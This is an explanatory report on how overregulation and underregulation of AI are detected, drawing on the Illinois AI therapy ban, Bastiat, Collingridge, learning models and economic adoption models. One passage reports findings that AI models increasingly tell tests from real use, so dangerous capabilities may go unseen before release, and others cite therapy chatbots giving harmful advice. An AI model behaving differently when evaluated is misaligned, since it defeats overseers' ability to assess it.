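# Noticing mistakes in AI policy: whether too much or too little regulation gives the clearer warning

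## What it takes to notice a policy mistake

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) too much or too little. An *overregulation error* is a restriction on AI whose total drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. An *underregulation error* is a missing or weak rule where an adequate one would have prevented harm that outweighed the rule's drawbacks. Most arguments about AI policy concern which error is more likely or more harmful. A separate question is how anyone would find out that a government had made one.

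In August 2025, Illinois became the first US state to ban AI therapy. According to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, the law bars AI tools from dealing directly with patients, making therapeutic decisions or drawing up treatment plans, and it came during a national shortage of professional therapists. EMARKETER's *AI therapy banned in Illinois* cites a Dartmouth study in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly among patients who used a therapy chatbot. The ban is an overregulation error if similar tools would have helped people who now get no treatment, and if that lost benefit is greater than the harm the ban prevents.

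IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, an interview with a health-law scholar at the University of Illinois, describes a market in the months before the ban in which companies sold chatbots as virtual therapists with no medical training or regulation behind them. The state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), cited a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. If real patients were getting such advice, and a modest vetting rule would have stopped it, then Illinois was regulating too little before the ban, though it may have regulated too much a few weeks later by passing it.

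### From a sign to a correction

*Feedback* here means information produced by a policy's results that reaches people able to change the policy. Suppose a company sells an unvetted therapy chatbot that tends to agree with whatever users say, and this makes some depressed users worse. This is plausible, since the Daily Herald reported a study by Berkeley researchers that found chatbots can drift toward encouraging harmful behaviour. Five things must happen before the state corrects its mistake, and each can fail.

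1. A sign appears. If the users decline slowly enough, none does. The harm is then *latent*: it exists, but nothing visible marks it yet.
2. Someone observes the sign. A user stops leaving the house, but lives alone, and the conversations sit in a private log.
3. Someone traces it to the policy. A doctor sees the decline and blames the illness, since depression often gets worse by itself. Even a doctor who suspects the chatbot still has to get from the chatbot to the rule that the state never wrote.
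4. The finding reaches a person with the power and the motive to act. The doctor writes to the company, which would lose customers by agreeing, or to a board that licenses people and has no authority over software.
5. Time remains. The legislature passes a good law the year after the user has died.

Noticing a mistake in the ban takes the same five steps. A patient whom the banned tool would have helped stays ill, and looks like every other ill person on a waiting list. Somebody may well count the people waiting, but the shortage of therapists is older than the law, so few will think to blame the law. The legislators who voted for the ban have little reason to look for harm from it. By the time a researcher has compared Illinois with its neighbours, the company that made the helpful tool may have closed.

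The *detection lag* is the time between the start of a harm or cost and its recognition. During a long lag, the harm accumulates unnoticed, and remedies available at the start may be gone by the end.

### Noticing is one thing, undoing another

*Detectability* is how likely people are to notice a mistake and trace it to its cause, and how soon. *Reversibility* is how fully and easily they can undo it once they notice it. A mistake can be detectable, reversible, both or neither, though the two properties are easy to confuse.

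If Illinois had drafted its ban so loosely that it also outlawed appointment-booking software, clinics across the state would have complained within a week and the legislature could have amended the text. An AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people is just as easy to see, but no later law can undo the deaths. A ban that leaves patients untreated without anyone noticing is hard to see but easy to undo. The legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote in any session, but the ban may stand for decades because legislatures rarely repeal rules they have no reason to doubt. The worst combination is a mistake that people can neither see nor undo, such as an undiscovered dangerous fault in a model that anyone can download. When somebody finds the fault, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

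Critics of regulation have a fair complaint about the third case. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which wants governments to rely on existing law while they gather evidence, warns of "irreversible regulatory costs". Rules can always be repealed, but repeal undoes only some of their effects. Lifting a ban does not give patients back the years they spent ill, or reassemble a company whose engineers have taken other jobs.

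### When a cost counts as a mistake

Suppose the Illinois ban keeps a thousand people from a chatbot that would have eased their depression, and fifty from one that would have talked them into something dangerous. Finding the thousand would reveal a real harm, but judging whether the ban is a mistake also requires knowing how much worse off they are and what would have happened to the fifty.

Incidents need the same care. EMARKETER also mentions a wrongful-death lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her teenage son fell into an abusive relationship with a chatbot that led to his suicide, and a Utah law that requires mental-health chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine. Such a death counts against a state without a law like Utah's only if the notice would have changed what happened. A rule that made companies cut off conversations about self-harm would have different drawbacks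 and a different chance of working, so the claim that something should have been done can't be checked until someone names the rule. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) makes the general point that the harm done by a mistaken intervention depends on the particular intervention, so anyone who wants to weigh the two errors has to name the candidate rule first.

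Judging that a policy regulates too much or too little requires a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under a different policy, and nobody can observe one directly. This makes the benefits of restriction invisible as well as the costs. A legislator defending a ban that works has to argue from injuries that never occurred.

### Seen and unseen effects

The idea that people misjudge policies because they see only some of the effects goes back at least to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. His *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* (1850) tells the story of a shopkeeper's son who breaks a window. The glazier earns six francs for the repair, and onlookers console the father by saying that accidents keep industry going. They overlook the shoemaker, from whom the father would have bought a pair of shoes with the same six francs. Industry as a whole has gained nothing, since the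 glazier's six francs would otherwise have gone to the shoemaker. Society is poorer by one window, because the father would have had a window and shoes and now has only a window. Bastiat thought that a trade restriction works in the same way, because people see the producer it protects and overlook those who lose from it.

Bastiat accepted that a policy can be worth its cost. The pamphlet's next chapter is about an army of a hundred thousand men who cost taxpayers a hundred million francs. Bastiat has no objection if national security requires them, because the nation then gets a benefit in return for its sacrifice. The fallacy is to count the sacrifice itself as a gain because the soldiers spend their pay in garrison towns.

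In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Adam Thierer argues that precaution is such a bad default because of its unseen costs, chiefly forgone innovation. He adds that precaution slows the discovery of better ways of doing things, because people who are not allowed to experiment do not learn from their errors.

Bastiat's category of the unseen includes two kinds of effect, and the difference matters for AI. Some effects are unseen because they come later. Bastiat's examples are debauchery, laziness and prodigality, which are pleasant at first and harmful later. People eventually discover these effects through painful experience, as they learn what fire does by being burned. Other effects are unseen because they never happen, like the sale of the shoes. Waiting does not reveal these, and the shoemaker does not even know that he lost a customer.

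The harm from overregulation consists largely of products that were never sold. With underregulation, people usually see the product and its convenience from the start, and the damage comes later. Parson, a legal scholar, describes this pattern in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The benefits of an innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete, immediate and easy to assign to particular people, while its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. Both sides of the regulation debate can therefore cite Bastiat's warning about the unseen. His warning doesn't settle whether a delayed harm becomes visible soon enough to help correct the mistake.

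### Collingridge and decisions that are cheap to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, took up that last question in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that these two conditions seldom coincide. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of the car, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone knew about these problems, other technologies and habits had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

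*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, uses the dilemma of control to argue for regulating AI now, before it is too deeply embedded to change. But rules also become hard to change, so the dilemma alone does not justify regulating early. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

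It is also less serious than it sounds. Parson points out that the United States and other industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. In some cases, such as pollutants from combustion, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. In others, such as civil aviation, operators built layers of precaution into a small number of standardised systems. Parson finds control much harder where the capability is diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. Parson also concedes that regulating late and then catching up counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

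Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage very little with Collingridge's proposed way out, which is advice on how to decide when one cannot predict. Since some decisions will turn out wrong, Collingridge recommended preferring those whose errors are easy to monitor, do little harm and can be corrected quickly. In practice this means keeping several options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, it means choosing the option with the lower fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and the case studies included nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the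 US space shuttle.

A policy mistake can produce evidence in its own favour, as in what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners forecast that demand will grow, and build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct. The planners get plenty of information from their policy, but they can't learn from it that a smaller system would have served as well.

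Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can say how much in the early days of a technology, which is when Collingridge most wants people to pay for it. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could estimate the cost of a network of air monitors either. A developer also can't spend the whole budget on finding errors, so someone must decide how much is enough. That depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge himself says is unknowable, and they might be trivial.

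This seriously weakens the theory, though perhaps less than Croy supposes. A government can see lead times and capital requirements on the first day and rank two options by them without forecasting anything. But to decide how much extra to pay for the more correctable option, it needs at least a rough idea of how bad an undetected mistake could be, and Croy is right that Collingridge has no way to provide one. Croy proposes, more modestly, ensuring that some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

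### Two rival claims

Many writers call the errors of regulating too much and too little "type I" and "type II", after the statistical terms for a false alarm and a miss, but they disagree about which is which. Kaivanto uses type I for wrongly blocking an innovation. The economist Walter Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*, likewise uses it for rejecting or delaying a safe and effective drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a similar critique of the same agency, calls that error type 2 and uses type 1 for letting a harmful drug through. The choice depends on whether one starts by presuming the product safe or dangerous, which is usually what is in dispute. This report therefore uses "overregulation error" and "underregulation error", which presume neither.

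Critics of regulation claim that overregulation is harder to notice than underregulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the long-run harm of AI rules lies in the projects, products and innovations that never materialise, and people don't complain about products that never existed. Faulty products, these critics argue, injure identifiable people who speak up. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* even calls the approval of a harmful drug a self-correcting error. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation, concludes that innovation should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. That advice is sound if people notice the problems in time to deal with them.

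People worried about AI risk argue that too little regulation is the mistake that gives no usable warning, because the most dangerous faults may stay hidden until the damage can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

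## Why a refused option leaves no evidence: models and experiments

The critics' claim that overregulation is the harder mistake to notice rests on *one-sided feedback*, a situation in which people learn the result of an option only if they accept it. Bans like the one in Illinois refuse an option. Researchers have made the claim precise using models and experiments involving apples and beans.

### Apple tasting

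Computer scientists call the simplest version of the problem "apple tasting". Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Apple Tasting* as a repeated game. Apples arrive one at a time, and some are rotten. The learner sees the outside of each apple and either tastes it or throws it away. The learner can find out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it.

Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one each count as one *mistake*. *Regret* is the learner's expected number of mistakes over T apples, minus the number that the best rule on some fixed list (such as "taste the red ones") would have made on the same apples. It measures what the learner loses by not knowing in advance which rule to follow. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never gets any better. If it grows more slowly, the extra mistakes per apple shrink towards zero.

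Raman and colleagues proved that, if the list of rules is simple enough to learn, a good strategy keeps regret to the order of the square root of T, up to a logarithmic factor, and no strategy can beat the square root on the worst sequence of apples. For the simplest lists and a million apples, their bounds put the regret between about 350 and 11,000, or at most about one extra mistake in ninety apples.

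One of their examples shows where the square root comes from. Apples come in countless varieties, only one of which is good, and the learner does not know which. Tasting an apple is then almost always a mistake, and finding it rotten rules out only that variety. This gives the learner a reason to throw every apple away, but if the good variety keeps arriving, a learner who does so can make T mistakes without ever suspecting it.

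The learner does better by tasting each apple of an untried variety with some small probability p. Over T apples, the learner then wastes at most about pT tastings on rotten fruit, and discards the good variety about 1/p times before first tasting it and learning that it is good. The total, pT + 1/p, is smallest when p is 1/√T, which makes it 2√T. With 10,000 apples, the learner should taste one untried apple in a hundred and expect up to about 200 mistakes, compared with only one for a learner who could see inside the discarded apples.

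In the reverse example, every variety is good except one. The learner tastes everything, bites into the rotten variety once, and makes no more mistakes. One bite is enough to correct a mistaken acceptance, but a mistaken refusal lasts until the learner deliberately accepts something that looks bad. This is why the good strategy in the first example includes about a hundred tastings of apples that are almost certainly rotten.

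A government following that strategy would license, at random, a few products that it expects to be harmful. Few governments would agree to this, and they would have a point, because the model treats both mistakes as equally bad. If tasting a rotten apple is a hundred times as bad as wasting a good one, the total loss becomes 100pT + 1/p, and with 10,000 apples the best p falls to one in a thousand. The learner then discards about a thousand good apples before finding out that they are good. If tasting a rotten apple is ten thousand times as bad, the best strategy tastes about one untried apple in the whole series. So a regulator who faces severe enough harm may be right to leave refusals untested, even knowing that some of them are wrong.

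The guarantee also concerns long series. Over 25 decisions, 2√T allows ten mistakes, and legislatures make few major decisions about AI.

A regulator might do better by choosing what to try first. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner pick the order, much as a company decides which job applicants to interview. For some lists of rules, this greatly reduces the number of mistakes. But when no rule on the list is perfect, which is surely the normal case in policy, worst-case regret still grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of apples. Well-chosen pilot projects can therefore help, but someone still has to try options that look bad.

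### Selective labels

One-sided feedback also misleads anyone who later studies the record. Raman and colleagues mention the example of predicting who will reoffend. If a court detains everyone it expects to reoffend, nobody learns whether they would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the cases a decision-maker selected.

If a judge grants bail to 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of those released commit a crime before trial, the judge hears about those 70. But nobody can tell from the court's files how many of the 300 in jail would have committed no crime if released. It could be anywhere from none to all of them. A judge who learns only from these files will find reasons to be stricter but none to be more lenient.

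So far this supports the critics of regulation, but the missing labels can also mislead in the other direction. The 10 per cent reoffending rate among the released may be too low for the detained, because the judge detained them for looking more dangerous, perhaps for reasons that nobody wrote down. Suppose the judge releases young men with a previous conviction only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and nobody records this in the files. A computer program trained on the files will predict that young men with a previous conviction rarely reoffend, and will recommend releasing them all.

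The same goes for chatbots. If a regulator approves the careful ones and refuses the rest, we can infer very little about what the refused ones would have done from a low rate of complaints about the approved ones. Critics can't cite the good record of approved products as evidence that the refused ones were harmless.

### The hot stove effect

A decision-maker may also try something, have bad luck and give up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the result the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. They show that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not will become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against new and risky options. It can arise without any aversion to risk, so a government that looks risk-averse may only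 have been learning from its own experience.

In a simple model, a country gets +3 or −1 with equal chance each time it uses some technology, so each use is worth +1 on average. The government bans the technology once the running total is negative. Half the time, the first use yields −1 and the government bans it immediately. If the first use yields +3, a later run of losses can still bring the total below zero and trigger the ban.

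Let q be the probability that the government eventually bans a good technology. Half the time the ban comes immediately. The other half, the total has to fall by four points, one point at a time, and each of those falls has the same probability q. So q = ½ + ½q⁴, which gives a q of about 54 per cent. Nobody uses the technology after a ban, so the total stops changing and the ban is permanent.

Now take a bad technology that yields +1 or −3 with equal chance, and so loses a point on average. Its first result is also misleading half the time, but a government misled by a good result keeps using the technology, and each further use is another chance to discover the mistake. The technology survives its first three uses only if all three go well, which happens one time in eight. The total is certain to fall below zero eventually, and on average this takes fewer than three uses.

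A more patient government that waited until the total reached −4 would ban the good technology only about 9 per cent of the time. But the bad technology would do four to six points of damage before the ban, compared with one to three under the impatient government. Denrell and March make the general point that adapting more slowly, or remembering bad results less reliably, protects good options from hasty rejection but also makes people persist with options that are poor in the long run.

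### Beans

People behave much as these models predict. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook reported five experiments with BeanFest, a computer game in which players try to survive in a world containing only beans. In the first experiment, 88 undergraduates started with 100 units of energy and saw 36 beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles, three times each. Eating a bean added or removed 10 units, and each turn used up one unit whether or not the player ate. Players learned nothing about a bean when they refused it. At the end, students received five cents for each unit they had left.

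Afterwards the students sorted the beans into good and bad. They got 77 per cent of the bad beans right but only 61 per cent of the good ones, where guessing would give 50. They had wrongly decided that some good beans were bad and stopped eating them, so they never discovered the mistake.

The gap between good and bad beans is better explained by missing information than by bad experiences being more memorable. In the second experiment, half of the 208 students learned what each refused bean would have done. The gap disappeared in that half but remained large among the students who learned only about the beans they accepted. Whether the instructions described the goal as winning points or avoiding losses made no difference to the gap.

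People explore less when they stand to lose more from a mistake. In the fourth experiment, 137 students played with unequal stakes. When good beans gave +10 and bad ones −2, they accepted 73 per cent of the beans they saw. When good beans gave +2 and bad ones −10, they accepted 63 per cent and knew less about the good beans. The apple arithmetic shows the same pattern, with a larger loss from rotten fruit leading to fewer tastings and longer-lasting wrong refusals.

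The fifth experiment comes closest to a public warning. Each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes recommended these beans and others advised against them, and either kind could be false. By the fourth such bean, students who had read a false recommendation had learned to avoid them as consistently as students who had read a correct warning. Students who had read a false warning did much worse in the final test than any other group. A minority ate the beans anyway, and those who ate more were far more likely to learn that the beans were good.

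Missing feedback explains only part of the players' behavior in the game. When Fazio and colleagues showed players new beans that lay halfway between known good and known bad ones, the players tended to call them bad, even if they had seen the result of every bean they refused. If officials share this tendency, they would still be somewhat suspicious of anything new even with better information about past refusals.

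### Showing people what they missed

Deciding which products to approve is harder than deciding which beans to eat, because a product has several features and someone has to work out which one made it fail. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a draft by Eggers, Wahle and Klingebiel, describes an experiment that used such a task. No journal seems to have published the draft. A CV at NYU Stern (2022) lists it without naming a journal, and the publications in Wahle (2025) don't include it.

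In the experiment, 123 people recruited online played the manager of a car company for 20 rounds. Each round offered a car with a particular engine, transmission and body style, and the manager could launch it or reject it. Each feature affected profit separately, and a car could earn from −9 to +9 points, with each point worth one cent. One group saw only the results of the cars they launched. Another also saw what each rejected car would have earned. A third saw a competitor's cars and results.

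Eggers and colleagues then asked whether recent mistakes improved people's next decision. Among managers who saw only their own launches, each recent bad launch raised the odds of a correct decision by 43 per cent, but they did not learn from cars they had wrongly rejected. For managers who also saw the missed profits, each recent wrong rejection raised the odds by 39 per cent. But these managers no longer learned from their bad launches, as if attention to one kind of mistake had crowded out attention to the other.

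The evidence for crowding-out is much weaker than the evidence for the basic result. When the experimenters simplified the cars to two features, managers in all three groups learned from bad launches, including those who saw the missed profits. This time no group learned from wrong rejections, even when the missed profits were on the screen. In both versions, people learned from bad launches when those were all they could see, and learned nothing from rejections whose results they couldn't see. Showing them the missed results may help, but not reliably.

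Information about a missed opportunity can also make people overcorrect. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), ran two experiments with 302 innovation managers in total. Managers who had wrongly abandoned a promising project were more inclined to keep a later, failing project going than managers who had wrongly persisted with a bad one. The missed opportunity had this effect by making them fear they would regret another exit, and the effect was found among people who focus strongly on possible gains. Similarly, a legislature that discovers one harmful ban might become too reluctant to pass the next one, and so regulate too little.

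### Decision-makers who differ

When one person refuses a case, we can sometimes estimate what would have happened from similar cases that someone else accepted. Many courts, for example, assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, 50 of whom reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 800 of another 1,000, 100 of whom reoffend. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 200 more, those 200 account for the 50 extra reoffenders. So a quarter of the people whom only the strict judge would detain would reoffend if released, and three quarters would not. We can't use this comparison to estimate how many of the 200 people whom both judges would detain would reoffend.

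Governments can learn from each other in the same way. In the hot stove example, a single world authority would ban the good technology 54 per cent of the time. If five countries each tried it and judged by their own results, the chance that all five would ban it would be about 5 per cent, and any country that kept it would show the others its benefits. But if all five react to the same notorious incident instead of their own separate experiences, they do no better than a single authority. Separate trials also do more harm when the technology is bad, because five countries have to try it to find that out.

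AI policy already has some of this variety. Illinois bans AI therapy while Utah requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT let economists compare Italian firms and workers with others. Such comparisons have limits. People in Illinois can still ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice, which blurs the difference between states with and without a ban. Companies also develop products for large markets. If the largest markets forbid a product, companies might never build it, and then there would be no evidence of its value even in the most permissive country.

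Officials also have to pay attention to a successful policy abroad before it can provide feedback at home. In the car experiment, managers learned from a competitor's successes mainly when they were ahead of that competitor. Those who had fallen behind concentrated on their own bad launches. These managers were online workers selling imaginary cars, so governments may behave differently.

A worldwide restriction would leave no permissive country to compare with. Officials would still have laboratory tests and whatever people had learned before the restriction began, so a ban on a widely used product would leave more evidence than a ban on one that nobody had tried. Worldwide permission would also remove a comparison. If every country allowed companion chatbots and loneliness slowly increased, researchers would have no unexposed population to compare with, but they could still study the chatbots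 and the people who used them.

The case for variety in policy is weakest where harm crosses borders. A country that lets a company publish a dangerous model for anyone to download is including other countries in its experiment, so they can't learn from its mistake without being exposed to the harm.

### When a bite does not settle the matter

In all these models and games, accepting an option promptly reveals the truth about it. BeanFest displayed a bean's effect as soon as the player ate it, and the car managers learned their exact profit after every launch. A therapy chatbot that slowly worsens an illness gives no such prompt signal, and economists have separate models for products whose use does not reveal their harm.

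A learner also has to survive a bad choice to learn from it. BeanFest players "died" if they ran out of energy, so Fazio and colleagues started them with enough to survive several bad beans. They also fixed the order of the first twelve beans so that an unlucky run would not kill a player too early.

If the bad technology in the hot stove example instead yielded +1 in 99 uses out of 100 and −1,000 in the other, it would lose about nine points per use on average, far worse than before. Yet there would be a 60 per cent chance that the first 50 uses all went well, and a government looking at a total of +50 would have no reason to stop. Continued use would eventually produce the loss of 1,000. A society that could absorb that loss would learn from it and ban the technology, but the feedback would come too late for a society that couldn't.

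## Economic models of learning about harm from use

Economists who model the adoption of AI have to make an assumption about how any harm becomes known. Some assume that people discover it only by using the technology. Others assume that it becomes known over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and others that a developer can find it by testing on a small group first. Their advice about how fast to adopt AI depends largely on which assumption they make.

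### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes that people can learn about harm from AI only by using it. In his model, a planner, meaning a government that cares only about total welfare, decides in each of two periods how widely society should adopt AI. Let x be the share of society that adopts it in the first period. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full adoption then also does damage d in each period. The damage is larger than the benefit, so nobody who knew the technology was harmful would want it. Partial adoption reduces both the benefit and the damage in proportion. The planner multiplies second-period benefits and damage by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1, because they come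 later.

If the technology is harmful, the harm becomes visible during the first period with probability x. A harmless technology never sets off a false alarm. No news is therefore good news, and Bayes' rule shows how good:

probability of harm after a quiet period = μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

The numerator is the probability that the technology is harmful and the harm stayed hidden. The denominator adds the probability that it is harmless. If μ is 30 per cent and half of society adopts, a period with no observed harm lowers the probability of harm to about 18 per cent. The probability falls to zero if everyone adopts, because any harm would have shown, and stays at 30 per cent if nobody does.

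Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption brings b − μd on average in the first period. If harm appears, the planner withdraws the technology and the second period is worth nothing. If none appears, which happens with probability 1 − μ, the planner continues and gains b again. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and this is at least zero when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans published the paper in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025. The January 2024 conference draft has d − δb in that denominator, but the minus sign must be an error, since the draft's expression for the total gives a plus.

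With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, adoption without learning would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were at most 25 per cent. Learning raises the limit to about 39 per cent. The minus sign would give 61 per cent, which is too high, because full adoption already loses 0.55 at 50 per cent. At μ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.43, and the planner should accept the expected loss now because of what adoption will reveal.

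A small rollout does worse in this example because it will probably reveal nothing even if the technology is harmful. If less than 22 per cent of society adopts, the probability of harm stays above 25 per cent even after a period in which no harm appears, so the planner abandons the technology whatever happens. A trial is worth running only if more than about 30 per cent adopt.

### When adoption cannot be undone

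In the irreversible version of the model, anyone who adopts the technology in the first period must keep it in the second. Full adoption at μ = 0.3 is now worth −0.38, because the harm shows as reliably as before but nobody can give up the technology in response.

Partial adoption leaves the people who have not yet adopted free to stay out, but it produces a weaker signal. At μ = 0.3, the best partial rollout covers about 38 per cent of society and is worth −0.07, so the planner should not adopt at all. At μ = 0.27, a permanent rollout to about 45 per cent is worth +0.07, although the planner would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn. At μ = 0.2, the planner would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but does better by stopping at about 69 per cent and waiting for news.

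Gans concludes that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still adopt a little in order to learn. The claim about pessimists holds only for mild ones. The draft's formula for the best rollout leaves out the comparison with no adoption, so in this example it gives some adoption as the best choice up to a harm probability of 33 per cent, when no adoption is better above about 29 per cent.

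### Harm that seldom shows

In Gans's model, full adoption exposes any harm within one period. That is a strong assumption for a chatbot that slowly worsens its users' depression, or a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. This report's own extension relaxes the assumption by changing the probability that a harmful technology is revealed as harmful from x to sx, where s measures how readily the harm shows. Gans's model is the case s = 1.

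Suppose that adoption is reversible, everyone adopts, and harm shows only one time in ten, so s = 0.1. With the same numbers as before, a quiet period lowers the probability of harm from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent. That is still above 25 per cent, so the planner should withdraw the technology even though no harm has shown. The second period is then worth nothing, and adoption is worth −0.2 instead of +0.43. A planner who took the quiet period as proof of safety and continued would expect to lose about 0.3 in total.

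In Gans's original model, a rollout to a tenth of society also lowers the probability from 30 to 28 per cent. With latent harm, society exposes everyone to the technology but learns only as much as it would from that tenth.

Gans notes that full adoption need not settle the question completely, and argues that it is enough if a quiet period would persuade the planner to continue. This condition is slightly too weak. If s is 0.3, a quiet period lowers the probability of harm to 23 per cent and the planner continues, but the whole plan still loses about 0.14. Adoption is worthwhile in this example only if harm shows at least 47 per cent of the time. The later section on tests for hidden faults has some evidence on how readily faults in AI systems show.

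The loss also depends on the model having only two periods. If the technology lasts for eight, and the planner withdraws it at the first sign of harm, full adoption is worth +0.13 even at s = 0.1, because a safe technology has more time to produce benefits. A harmful one would still have a 43 per cent chance of going unnoticed for all eight periods. So adopting a technology can be reasonable even when it is a poor way of finding out whether the technology is safe.

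### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about harm only as time passes. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at random at a constant rate λ, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Only the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of those cannot switch back.

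The disaster is the only signal in this model, and everybody recognises it as soon as it arrives. Until then, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After ten years without a disaster, μ is 13 per cent, and after forty it is about 3 per cent.

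Because using the technology reveals nothing about its harms, the planner waits, then starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years, and the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly here because the damage grows with its capabilities, while society gives up little in a short delay compared with the long future in which it can enjoy the technology.

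Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that a disaster would arrive at the same time even if nobody used the technology. This is a strange assumption, but they defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, or might increase the risk, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors in future work.

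Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" because it implies that researchers can find the harm without releasing the product. Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, where trials resemble ordinary use, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first and change behaviour only after wide deployment. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

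With the earlier numbers, adopting the technology is worth 0.43 if adoption is reversible and always exposes harm. Keeping it off the market for one period while a laboratory tests it is worth 0.63 if the laboratory never misses harm, because nobody suffers in the meantime. If the laboratory finds harm only three times in four, the two plans are about equal, and if it finds harm less often than that, adoption is better.

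The answer probably differs from one effect of AI to another. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack may be easier to see in a test than in ordinary use, where attackers conceal what they are doing. Laboratory tests will show very little of its effect on how much children learn at school.

### Testing on a few people first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study beta testing, in which a developer tries a system on a limited group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. In their model, the chance of learning something from n testers is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain of learning and α is below 1. If α = ½, testing on 1% of κ gives a 10% chance of learning something, and testing on 25% gives a 50% chance. The first testers add the most to this chance, so some testing is always worthwhile when the risk is too high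 for immediate release.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, testing on a tenth of society were enough to show for certain whether use causes harm. The expected loss in the first period would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the value of the plan would rise from 0.43 to 0.61. If certainty required testing the whole population, the expected loss would stay at 0.2.

The model also assumes that everyone knows whether a test has produced information. If it hasn't, the planner's beliefs don't change, so an uninformative test can't be mistaken for a clean result. Real testers often can't tell the two apart, because an absence of reported problems may mean that the system is safe or that the test was poor at finding problems.

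Guerreiro and colleagues allow a system's short-run effects to differ from its long-run effects, but only by a random error that averages out to zero. The error from slow harms doesn't average out, because if damage takes ten years to develop, every one-year test will understate it.

Their recommended policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to general release or must first be tested on a limited number of people, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society and so underestimate their future tax bills. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Without regulation, developers would also test on more people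 than the planner would, because developers ignore most of the harm to others.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release in order to learn about risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

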